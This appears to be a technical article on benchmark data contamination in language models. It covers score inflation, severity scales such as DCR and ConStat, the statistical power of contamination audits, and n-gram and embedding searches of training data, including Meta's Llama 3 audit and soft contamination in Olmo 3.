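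OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because it concluded that improvements increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks, which added about as much to its score as this rise. This doesn't prove that exposure caused the rise, since some of those solutions may have been good guesses and earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

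### The direction of the error

The harm from an inflated score also depends on what a high score means. Some evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. If exposure inflates such a score, the developer may add safeguards or delay a release unnecessarily. On a safety benchmark, a high score means that the model behaves well, so inflation may lead the developer to release a model that needs more work. This argument is based on how people use the scores, not on experiments.

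*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety benchmark to which the second case applies. It tests how chatbots respond to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime and self-harm, and gives each system one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". It is meant partly to help organizations decide whether a system is ready for deployment. A developer who trained a model on the test prompts and suitable refusals could raise the model's grade without making it equally safe on new prompts. Besides a practice set, the benchmark has a hidden set of prompts, which makes direct exposure less likely.

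Errors towards caution also do harm, because unnecessary restrictions can keep a useful model from people who need it, and repeated false alarms may lead decision-makers to trust the evaluation less. A contaminated dangerous-capability score also isn't a dependable lower bound on the model's real ability, because it can be higher than that ability. These results are commonly interpreted as lower bounds, and *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends doing so because better prompts or tools might reveal more ability.

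The same benchmark can inform several decisions, and a misleading score can have different consequences for each. OpenAI uses coding evaluations to track capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and affect research priorities. An inflated coding score might prompt extra precautions when used to track risk, and lead a research team to neglect a real weakness when used to set priorities.

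### Severity levels based on overlap

*Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (Xu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) instead grades contamination by what leaked, defining four levels of increasing severity.

| Level | What the training data contains |
|---|---|
| Semantic | Material on the same topic or from the same source as the benchmark |
| Information | Facts about the benchmark, such as how often each answer occurs |
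| Data | Test items without their answers |
| Label | Test items with their answers |

The scale ranks levels of contamination by their expected effect, but it doesn't estimate how many points each level adds to a score. It also doesn't account for the fraction of the benchmark that was exposed, the number of copies, when the model saw them, or how much room the model had to improve. For example, a single item leaked with its answer is at the highest level, but it can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the score on a 1,000-item benchmark.

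The order of the levels is plausible in some cases. In the translation experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues, leaking both the source sentences and their translations had a much larger effect than leaking either alone. Other results fit the order less well. Palavalli and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, an older model, extra pretraining on test data and then fine-tuned it on ordinary training examples. In most of their summarization experiments, exact copies of the test data helped about as much as new data of the same kind. Fine-tuning directly on the test data helped more than any form of exposure during pretraining, so the effect also depended on the stage of training, which the levels don't account for.

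Paraphrases are also hard to place on the scale. A later paper by some of the same researchers gives reworded exam questions as an example of the semantic level, the least severe. But Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4, which was a much stronger model at the time.

### The DCR score

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) turn the four levels into a numerical correction in that later paper, *DCR* (Data Contamination Risk). They ask a model roughly 20 questions for each level. A person judges whether each response shows signs of contamination, and the level's score is the share of responses that do.

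A set of fuzzy rules then combines the four scores. Fuzzy logic allows a number to belong partly to several categories, so a score of 0.55 counts as half "medium" and one-sixth "high". One rule classifies contamination as severe if the data or label score is high. The result is a DCR Factor between 0 and 1, which reduces the reported accuracy:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − DCR Factor)

This gives a definite number, unlike the four levels alone, but it is hard to interpret as a clean score. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, Qwen2.5-7B scored 94.6% and received a factor of 0.676. Its adjusted accuracy was 30.7%, although random guessing would give about 50%. If 30.7% were its clean accuracy on typical items, the model would need to have seen at least 92% of the test to score 94.6%. Xu and colleagues caution that the adjusted figure includes a judgment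 of risk and is not the model's exact performance without contamination.

The method was tested on nine models trained further on material from each level, with a reported average error below 4 points on each of three benchmarks. This error is measured from the model's adjusted score before the extra training, not from a known clean score. For Qwen2.5-7B on SST-2, that earlier score was the same implausible 30.7%. The two InstructLM models give a better test because their initial factor was zero, so their earlier scores were unadjusted. After exposure at the data and label levels, their adjusted SST-2 scores were still about 12 to 13 points too high.

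The factor can also fail to reflect a large change in the score. In LIAR2, a model rates the truth of political statements on a six-point scale. Label-level training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 24.4% to 45.7%, but its DCR Factor fell slightly, from 0.570 to 0.565. The correction therefore did not remove the 21-point gain, and the adjusted score nearly doubled, from 10.5% to 19.9%.

The questions may be part of the problem. One sample question for the semantic level asks what makes fake news detection difficult, and another asks whether Donald Trump is or was president. A capable model can answer both without having seen the benchmark. General knowledge could therefore raise both the factor and accuracy, producing the strong correlation that Xu and colleagues treat as support for their method.

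### Severity based on excess performance

*ConStat* comes closer to measuring distortion because it starts with the model's score. It predicts the model's score on the original benchmark from its score on a similar reference benchmark, using other models to adjust for differences in difficulty. It then estimates the effect of contamination as δ, the actual score minus the predicted one. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 72% against a predicted 37%, so δ is 35 percentage points. If exposure also raised the model's score on the reference benchmark, δ would understate the distortion.

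Dekoninck and colleagues also rank contamination by how poorly the performance gain carries over to other questions. They consider it worst if the gain disappears when someone rewords the items, less severe if it disappears on new items of the same kind, and least severe if it disappears only on a different benchmark for the same task. This ranking can conflict with the risk of a wrong decision. A 20-point gain of the mildest type can put the wrong model first, while a 2-point gain of the worst type may change no decision.

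## What determines whether an audit can detect contamination?

How strongly a negative audit result counts as evidence against contamination depends on the test's power. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) proposes a way to estimate that power before an audit. In its theory, power depends on the exposed fraction α, the number of items m, and the separability ρ, which measures how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen items.

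### The benchmark as a mixture

The auditor probes every item in the same way and records the outcome, such as a set of token probabilities or a generated answer. Let P₀ be the distribution of outcomes for unseen items and P₁ the distribution for seen items. If the model saw a fraction α of the benchmark, the outcome for a randomly chosen item follows the mixture

Q = (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁

The audit has to distinguish Q from P₀. When α is small, the two distributions are similar even if seen and unseen items look quite different. In the following invented example, a probe sorts items into three levels of familiarity.

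| Familiarity | Unseen items (P₀) | Seen items (P₁) | Ratio r = P₁/P₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| High | 15% | 20% | 1.33 |
| Very high | 5% | 20% | 4 |

If the model saw 10% of the benchmark, the expected shares are 78%, 15.5% and 6.5%, close to those for a clean benchmark.

The theory assumes that the clean controls differ from the benchmark items only in exposure, that items behave independently, and that P₀ and P₁ do not depend on how many items leaked. The last assumption can fail. For example, training on leaked ARC-Easy answers raised a model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge questions that were not in its training data.

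### Separability

Shihab and colleagues define separability by a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the chi-square divergence:

ρ² = Σ (P₁ − P₀)² / P₀

The sum, taken over all possible outcomes, equals the variance of the ratio r among unseen items. In the example, ρ² is about 0.52 and ρ is about 0.72. Most of the sum comes from the "very high" level, because an outcome that is rare for unseen items but common for seen ones is strong evidence of exposure.

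If seen and unseen items produce the same outcomes, ρ is zero and no audit of this kind can work, even if the whole benchmark leaked. At the other extreme, if some outcome occurs only for seen items, ρ is infinite and a single such outcome proves exposure. Separability depends on the model, the benchmark, the form of the leak, the probe and the auditor's access, so an auditor can't determine from α and m alone whether exposure is detectable.

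### A limit on the power of any test

For a single item, the probability of its outcome under Q divided by the probability under P₀ is 1 + α(r − 1). Among unseen items this ratio averages 1 and has variance α²ρ². The ratios for m independent items multiply, and the variance of their product is (1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1. Half the square root of this variance limits how much more often any test can report contamination on an exposed benchmark than on a clean one. For a test with false-positive rate τ, therefore,

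power ≤ τ + ½ √((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1)

Power also can't exceed 100%. When the added term is small, it is close to ½αρ√m, so detectability depends on the product αρ√m.

GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items. If α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, then α²ρ² = 0.0025, and 1.0025 to the power of 198 is about 1.64. Subtracting 1 and taking half the square root gives 0.40. No test of the outcomes with a 5% false-positive rate can therefore have more than about 45% power.

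Even 45% is optimistic, because the bound is a ceiling that real tests may not reach. Shihab and colleagues also derive the power of the best possible test when the benchmark is large and α is small:

power ≈ 1 − Φ(1.645 − αρ√m)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and 1.645 corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate. For the 198 items, the formula gives only about 17%. The next table uses the same α and ρ for benchmarks of other sizes.

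| Items | Upper bound on power | Approximate power of the best test |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19% | 9% |
| 198 | 45% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 47% |
| 2,500 | 100% | 80% |

An auditor needs four times as many items to detect contamination with the same power when the exposed fraction is half as large. Most benchmarks have a fixed size, so the auditor usually needs a probe with higher separability instead. Choosing each question based on earlier answers can focus the audit on more informative probes, but Shihab and colleagues prove that a similar limit applies. They also show that αρ√m still determines detectability when the auditor tests every item of a benchmark with a fixed, unknown set of exposed items.

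### Planning an audit with a real detector

Nobody knows the exact distributions P₀ and P₁ for a real model. Most detectors give each item a single score, and an auditor who has both seen and unseen controls can estimate the detector's efficacy:

e = |mean score on seen items − mean score on unseen items| / standard deviation on unseen items

Efficacy can't exceed ρ, and it equals ρ only if the score changes linearly with the ratio r. A detector that scores low, high and very high familiarity as 0, 1 and 2 has an efficacy of 0.65, compared with a ρ of 0.72. It loses some information because it treats the two steps between levels as equal.

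If the audit compares the mean score on the benchmark with the mean on clean controls, the smallest exposed fraction it can detect with 80% power is approximately

α_min ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

The constant 2.486 is the sum of 1.645, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 5%, and about 0.84, which corresponds to a power of 80%. The table gives α_min for several benchmark sizes, including 30 items, which is the number of problems in one year of the AIME mathematics competition.

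| Efficacy | 30 items | 198 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | none | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | none | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

"None" means the audit would have less than 80% power even if the model had seen every item. With an efficacy of 0.5, an audit of 30 items is reliable only if nearly the whole benchmark leaked.

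These figures assume that the auditor knows the mean score for unseen items exactly. An auditor who estimates it from n clean controls has to replace m with

m_eff = 1 / (1/m + 1/n)

With 198 benchmark items and 198 controls, m_eff is 99, and α_min at an efficacy of 0.5 rises from 0.35 to 0.50. A small set of controls also limits how far testing more benchmark items can lower α_min. With 250 controls, m_eff stays below 250 however many items the auditor tests, so α_min at the same efficacy stays above 0.31.

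### Why AUROC on single items does not settle the question

AUROC measures how well a detector separates one seen item from one unseen item, whereas a benchmark audit pools many items. A detector that flags 40% of seen items and 20% of unseen items has an AUROC of only 0.60. If the model saw half of a 1,000-item benchmark, this detector would flag about 300 items instead of the 200 expected on a clean benchmark, far too many to be chance. If the model saw half of a 30-item benchmark, the detector would flag about 9 items instead of 6, but a clean benchmark would also produce 9 or more flags about 13% of the time.

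Detectors with the same AUROC can also differ in power. A second detector that flags 25% of seen items and 5% of unseen ones also has an AUROC of 0.60. Its efficacy is 0.92, compared with 0.5 for the first, because its false alarms are rarer and add less noise to the total. By the planning formula, the smallest exposed fraction the second detector could find on 198 items is 0.19, compared with 0.35 for the first.

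### Why less access cannot raise separability

An auditor can compute token probabilities from the weights, and can generate text by drawing tokens at random from those probabilities. The data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory, implies that ρ can't rise when an auditor computes one view of the model from another:

ρ(black-box) ≤ ρ(gray-box) ≤ ρ(white-box)

In the familiarity example, suppose a second auditor learns only whether an item's familiarity is low. The other two levels merge into one, which contains 20% of unseen items and 40% of seen ones. Its ratio is 2, the average of 1.33 and 4 weighted by how common each level is among unseen items. Averaging can't increase the variance of the ratios. Since ρ² is that variance, ρ can't increase either, and here it falls from 0.72 to 0.5. On 198 items with 10% exposed, the best test's approximate power falls from 26%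 to 17%. Sampling text from the model's probabilities has a similar effect, because different probabilities can produce the same word.

A black-box auditor can recover part of this loss by asking for the same continuation many times. *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) uses the fact that a text's frequency among the samples approximates the probability the model gives it. In the earlier observatory example, the probability of the word "mounting" was 0.5 for an exposed model and 0.01 for an unexposed one. In 100 attempts, the exposed model would produce the word about 50 times and the unexposed one about once. Distinguishing 0.01 from 0.02 would take far more attempts. Because all these attempts are on one item, they raise ρ towards the gray-box limit but don't increase m.

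In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) compared exact and sampled probabilities on the open model Pythia-6.9B. They tested whether a passage's average log-probability revealed that the model had trained on it.

| Passage length | AUROC with exact token probabilities | AUROC with 100 samples per word |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 0.635 | 0.599 |
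| 64 tokens | 0.600 | 0.580 |
| 128 tokens | 0.652 | 0.651 |

Sampling recovered most of the signal, but the signal was weak. The full method also precedes the passage with texts the model is known to have seen or not seen, and compares the results. With 100 samples per word, its average AUROC was 0.84 to 0.88, well above the figures for exact probabilities in the table. This is consistent with the inequality, which ranks the best detection possible with each kind of access. A good black-box detector can still outperform a poor gray-box one, but a gray-box auditor could make the same comparison with exact probabilities.

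Sampling is also expensive. When they tested three commercial models, Niu and colleagues reduced the samples to ten per word in each of three contexts. Testing 7,898 words still took about 240,000 requests and cost $78 to $267 per model.

### Do the predictions hold in practice?

Shihab and colleagues first tested whether efficacy predicts power. They measured e on one set of controls, then built audit sets from other items, mixing seen and unseen ones in known proportions. Each audit used a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the benchmark and control labels to see how often a difference as large as the observed one arises by chance. Across six combinations of model and text source, the predictions for the best detector explained 83% to 98% of the variation in observed power (R²). The average error was 3 to 11 percentage points overall, and 6 to 25 points where power was between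 20% and 90%.

These results support the arithmetic, but they don't show that the detectors found exposure. The seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and a classifier could separate them from the text alone with an AUROC of about 0.95. The detectors may also have responded to differences between the collections. All six combinations therefore failed a validity check that Shihab and colleagues had set in advance.

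For a better test, they randomly split texts from a single source into two halves of 700 and continued training a model on one half, with four copies of each text. They did this for six small models and two sources. Nine of the twelve combinations passed the validity checks, which also required the scores of clean controls to remain stable. Shihab and colleagues then used the planning formula in reverse, to find how many items would give 80% power at α = 0.2:

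m ≈ (2.486 / (αe))²

After a correction for the 250 clean controls, the formula gave recommended sizes of 14 to 72 items. Actual power was clearly below 80% in all nine combinations, ranging from 1% to 74%.

In an earlier round of the experiment, the formula failed even though efficacy was similar in the calibration and audit sets. Shihab and colleagues suspect that the normal approximation is inaccurate with so few items and that the permutation test is somewhat conservative, but they did not test these explanations separately.

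The approximation can fail, for example, with a detector that flags 95% of exposed items and 5% of unexposed ones. Its efficacy is about 4.1, so if the auditor knows the detector's false-positive rate exactly, the formula recommends testing 10 items when 20% of the benchmark is exposed (α = 0.2). To keep its own false-positive rate at or below 5%, the test must require at least three flags, because a clean set would produce two or more about 9% of the time. The exposed benchmark produces three or more only about 41% of the time, partly because 11% of random 10-item samples would contain no exposed items.

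Simulation gave better results than the formula. Shihab and colleagues wrote a planner that repeatedly simulates audits from the scores of the calibration controls and runs the actual permutation test on each. It searches for the smallest audit that reaches 80% power with some margin for error, then checks that size on a separate set of controls and increases it if necessary. The planner recommended 30 to 120 items in eight of the nine combinations. Power was at least 80% in six of them and about 79% in the other two, which is too close to the target to count as a clear failure. The planner produced no recommendation for the ninth, where the formula had recommended 22 items, which gave only 1% power.

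The formula may be less misleading for weaker detectors, because it gives larger audit sizes for them. In three training runs with efficacies of about 0.6 to 0.9, it gave sizes between 208 and 371 items. Audits first reached 80% power at 256 items in one run and at 512 in the other two. Shihab and colleagues doubled the size at each step, so fewer items might have been enough. The α_min values in the earlier table are therefore best treated as rough and probably optimistic, especially for 30 items.

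### A certificate for the exposed fraction

A significant test result shows that some items leaked, but not how many. Shihab and colleagues therefore also derived a certificate, a lower bound on α that holds with 95% confidence. The starting point is a simple estimate:

α ≈ (mean benchmark score − mean unseen score) / (mean seen score − mean unseen score)

The certificate reduces the numerator and increases the denominator to allow for sampling error in all three means. The samples must be independent and the scores must lie between 0 and 1, but the score distributions can have any shape.

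This generality leaves the certificate with very low power. It returned a lower bound of zero in every test with 512 benchmark items. With 250 clean controls, the allowances in the numerator add up to about 0.17, while the mean scores for seen and unseen items differed by 0.11 to 0.26. Even with the largest difference, about 64% of the benchmark would have to be exposed before we could expect a positive bound. Shihab and colleagues estimate that certifying an exposed fraction of 0.1 to 0.2 would require roughly 3,500 to 79,000 items in each group. A bound of zero at ordinary benchmark sizes is therefore uninformative, although a positive bound would be strong evidence of exposure.

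### How the form of the leak changes the signal

To measure the effect of different leaks, Shihab and colleagues continued training Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, on text that included questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. In each of five runs, they inserted four copies of up to 200 items and held out 200 others. They measured the difference in average log-probability between exposed and held-out items, then subtracted the same difference in a matched model trained without the leak. The last column of the table uses this signal as the efficacy in the planning formula.

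| Form of exposure | Signal, in standard deviations (mean ± spread over runs) | Smallest detectable fraction of 198 items |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim question and answer | 1.01 ± 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 ± 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Shuffled word order | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Answer only | −0.01 ± 0.07 | none |

The first three forms came in the same order in every run. Without the matched clean model, answer-only exposure would also have seemed to leave a trace, with an efficacy of 0.19. The clean model showed the same difference between the two groups of items, so the leak had not caused it. The experiment did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether the leaked answers changed the score.

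The size of the gaps between forms is less certain. Only 138 of the 200 paraphrases passed the quality checks, so the model saw fewer leaked items in the paraphrase condition. With only five runs, the differences between neighboring forms were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The detectable fractions apply to this small model soon after it saw four copies, and a longer training run could weaken the signal.

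### Where the theory applies

Shihab and colleagues ran only gray-box detectors, on models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. They have not tested the planner with black-box access or on current large models, and they have not compared its predictions with a published audit of 25 models.

The limit on power applies only to evidence from a model's behavior. An auditor who searches the training data can find a copied item even if the item left no trace in the model. A benchmark's creator can also avoid the limit by planting a marker, such as a long random string, in the test files. A model that wasn't trained on the files has almost no chance of producing the string, so one reproduction is strong evidence of exposure, whatever the size of the benchmark.

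The theory is harder to apply to a closed model because an outside auditor usually has no items the model is known to have seen and often lacks well-matched clean controls. Without these, the auditor can't estimate e or α unless further assumptions hold. The auditor can still assume an efficacy and use the planning formula to interpret a negative result. For instance, if e is 0.5, a negative audit of 198 items does little to rule out exposed fractions well below 0.35.

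## What can be found by searching the training data?

An auditor with access to the training data can search it for the test items, and the result depends on what counts as a match. To estimate how contamination affected the score, the auditor also has to combine the search results with the model's answers.

### Matching one item

Most searches compare n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. The invented question "When did the Tarn Valley observatory retire its brass telescope, and why?" has 12 words. Suppose the training data contains two similar passages:

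- "The quiz asked: when did the Tarn Valley observatory retire its old telescope, and why?"
- "Should the Tees Valley observatory retire its brass telescope, and why?"

Auditors often first normalize the texts by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which introduced an open training corpus, also removed common words and filtered out stock phrases such as exam instructions.

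The auditor next chooses the window length, n, in words. If n is eight, the question contains five overlapping windows. The first passage matches the first window, and the second passage matches the last. If n is ten, neither passage matches. The auditor can also allow mismatches, so that a match continues past a changed word. With one mismatch allowed, the first passage matches every word of the question except "brass".

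A contamination score then summarizes the matches as a number from 0 to 1. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of calculating it. The table applies them to the observatory question and allows one mismatch in the last two rows.

| Metric | What the score measures | First passage only | Both passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram match | Share of the item's windows that occur in the data | 0.20 | 0.40 |
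| Token match | Share of its words that lie in a matching window | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Token extend | The same, but a match can continue past a changed word | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Longest match | Share of its words in the single longest match | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The second passage is about a different observatory, but it raises the first three scores. It doesn't affect the longest-match score because that metric doesn't combine fragments from different documents.

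Finally, a threshold splits the benchmark into clean and contaminated items. At a threshold of 0.5, n-gram match classifies the question as clean, while the other three metrics flag it. Kocyigit and colleagues counted a test item as contaminated if the longest match covered more than 70% of the test sentence or its translation. By that rule, about 10% of their translation test items were already in the training data before they inserted any.

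### Choosing a rule by its estimated gain

Nobody has a list of the truly contaminated items against which to check these rules. Singh and colleagues instead judge a rule by its estimated performance gain, the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items that the rule leaves as clean. If the rule flags a share f of the items, this equals

estimated gain = f × (accuracy on flagged items − accuracy on clean items)

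If a rule flags 40% of a benchmark, and the model scores 80% on those items and 70% on the rest, its overall score is 74% and the estimated gain is 4 points.

Singh and colleagues' method, ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method), measures how this gain changes with the threshold. A very low threshold flags items for trivial overlaps, such as the phrase "a mosaic with chips of" in a word problem, while a very high one leaves leaked items in the clean group. For each model and benchmark, they chose the threshold with the largest gain relative to the standard error of the clean score.

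Singh and colleagues applied ConTAM to 13 benchmarks and seven models, four from Meta's Llama 1 family and three from the open Pythia family. Longest match gave a significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other metrics. It was the only metric with a significant gain on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP. However, it did worse than the others on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely ending for a passage. HellaSwag is scored by comparing the probabilities of the endings, and Singh and colleagues suspect that scattered fragments of the right ending in the training data can raise its probability.

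Windows longer than eight tokens missed relevant items on almost every benchmark. On PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about everyday objects, 67.9% of items had at least one match with a window of eight but only 33.8% with a window of ten. Singh and colleagues tested no window shorter than eight, so a shorter one might work better. Counting only n-grams that occurred at least five times also missed items associated with higher scores. A single occurrence is therefore worth flagging, although this doesn't show that one copy is enough to change a model's answer. Allowing mismatches barely changed the ranking of items from most to least contaminated.

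The best thresholds were mostly low, such as about 0.08 for MMLU and 0.11 for GSM8K. With these settings, the largest Llama 1 model had an estimated gain of 18 points on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, and 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers had underestimated the effect of contamination. But their procedure probably overestimates the effect somewhat, because choosing the metric and threshold with the strongest result also favors results that are strong partly by chance.

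### Meta's audit of Llama 3

Meta largely followed this approach when it audited its Llama 3 models in 2024. It used windows of eight tokens and the token-match score, with a separate threshold for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Items flagged | Estimated gain, 8B | Estimated gain, 70B | Estimated gain, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
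| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Natural Questions consists of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. Meta flagged more than half of them, but the 405B model scored only about 1.5 points higher on the flagged items than on the rest. The gap may be small because many matches didn't include the answer, or because the model had learned the same facts from other pages and would have answered correctly anyway. In either case, the share of flagged questions is a poor measure of how much contamination distorted the score.

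The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that the method works worst where the search finds the most matches. The search flagged 95% of the items, so the comparison rests on the remaining 5%, on which the 405B model scored about 43 points lower. Those few items may come from unusually hard tasks. Meta published no estimate for MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HumanEval and MBPP, because the overlap was so high that it could not get a good one even with higher thresholds.

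### Why the estimated gain is not the distortion

The estimated gain is a correlation, and the flagged items may simply be easier. Let g be the mean effect of exposure on the flagged items, and let d be the difference in accuracy between flagged and clean items that would exist without any exposure. If exposure has no effect on the clean items, then

estimated gain = f × (g + d)

The distortion is only f × g. Suppose a rule flags 30% of a benchmark, and a model trained on none of the benchmark would score 80% on the flagged items and 60% on the others. The estimated gain is 6 points, even though the distortion is zero. This could easily happen, because common topics lead to both more matching text and better model performance. The estimate can also be too low. If the flagged items are harder by 10 points and exposure adds 10 points, the estimated gain is zero despite a real effect.

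Singh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that an unrestricted search for the metric with the highest gain could select easy items. Training a second model without the matching text would separate g from d, as in the controlled experiments on exposure, but this is expensive.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports such a retraining on a small scale, to check whether benchmark overlap explained the advantage of a new method for selecting training text. The researchers deleted the 0.13% of 630 million documents that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark, then trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens of the rest. They concluded that overlap did not explain the advantage and that a model trained on the filtered data cannot have memorized the test items. The second claim is too strong, because a 13-word filter leaves paraphrases in place.

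### What open corpora contain

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched about 35 terabytes of public text, mostly from the web, for items from 24 benchmarks. (This is not the team behind the DCR score.) They split each item into strings of 50 characters and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings occurred in the text. The table gives the share of benchmark items that were dirty when checked against DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages up to 2022, and against a raw web crawl from January 2025.

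| Benchmark | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| MMLU | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| GSM8K | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 10.0% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0.9% |

The last three rows show newer benchmarks spreading onto the web, although 10% of AIME 2024 is only three problems. These rates are for public text, and a developer who filters it before training may remove many of the copies.

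An item can also be dirty because the training data contains its source text rather than the question itself. For reading-comprehension tests such as SQuAD, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage the questions are about. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so most of those matches are probably copies of the source document, like the history article behind the observatory question. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* similarly attributes its matches for MMLU and two other benchmarks to shared passages rather than leaked answers.

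Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the dirty items by what the matching documents contained. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format and 10.9% without an answer. In the 2025 crawl, the figures were 58% and 30.2%. Only 1% to 3% were false matches, mostly for very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?"

### Paraphrases, translations and semantic matching

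String matching fails when someone has rewritten the item. The earlier paraphrase of the observatory question shares no sequence of eight words with the original. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training corpus translated into 36 languages, reports that translation has the same effect. The developers' filter removes a document only if the matching n-grams occur fewer than ten times in the corpus, which presumably protects common phrases. It would also miss a test item that people had copied ten or more times.

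The soft search in *SoftMatcha 2* compares the meanings of individual words. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 items from seven benchmarks. Soft search flagged another 36, of which 29 were genuine matches. Eighteen of those had slightly different wording or punctuation, and the other 11 had different numbers, such as a problem about two numbers with a sum of 139 instead of 25. The tool can't match "U.S." with "United States", so it finds only close variants.

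To find looser variants, auditors use an embedding model, which converts each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) describes a method that retrieves the training passages most similar to each test item, then asks a language model whether each passage is a rephrased copy of the item.

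The second step matters because similarity alone produces many false positives. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) compares methods on CM-2K, a cybersecurity benchmark. For one training dataset, embeddings flagged 33.3% of the items, the language model confirmed 3.1%, and n-gram search found none.

A stricter similarity threshold doesn't prevent mistaken removals. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) examines data for reinforcement learning, where many problems reuse a template with new numbers. In its sample, 20% of removals were mistaken at a threshold of 0.95 and 25% at 0.98. Adding a language-model judge reduced the errors.

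The false-positive rate also depends on the definition of contamination. *What Should We Remove?* treats a benchmark problem with changed numbers as a legitimate training example, while *SoftMatcha 2* counts it as a leak. This difference matters most for mathematics problems, where changing the numbers changes the answer but not the method.

### Soft contamination in Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term soft contamination for training data that matches a test item in content but not in wording. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, using embeddings to find candidates and a language model to judge them. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming competition site.

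They checked the judge against 190 pairs they had labeled by hand. It recognized at least 96% of the pairs with the same task. When the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs.

The judge checks 100 candidates per test item, so even this small error rate could produce several false duplicates for an item that has none. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs. They also estimate that about 40% of the closest candidates for MBPP were real duplicates, far more than this error rate would produce.

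The broad definition of a duplicate is a more serious reason for caution. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only the algorithm. For example, one MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the numbers of zeros and ones in any part of a binary string. Its "duplicate" is a standard exercise on finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers, and many teachers would call practicing on it ordinary study. Near-verbatim restatements made up only 15% of the CodeForces pairs and 2% of the MBPP pairs.

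Fine-tuning experiments partly support the broad definition. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that require several steps of reasoning. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86–88% on both halves of the benchmark. Training on similar passages that were not duplicates barely changed accuracy. Training on the rewritten items did not change accuracy on a related detective benchmark, but accuracy there was close to chance throughout, so this is weak evidence that the improvement was specific to MuSR.

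In a more realistic test, duplicates made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. After ten passes over the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the MuSR items without duplicates than models trained on clean data.

This pattern makes estimated performance gain a less reliable measure of distortion. If an auditor flagged exactly the half of MuSR that had duplicates, the model would score about the same on the flagged and clean items. The estimated gain would then be close to zero, even though the overall score had risen by about 20 points.

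### What developers disclose about their checks

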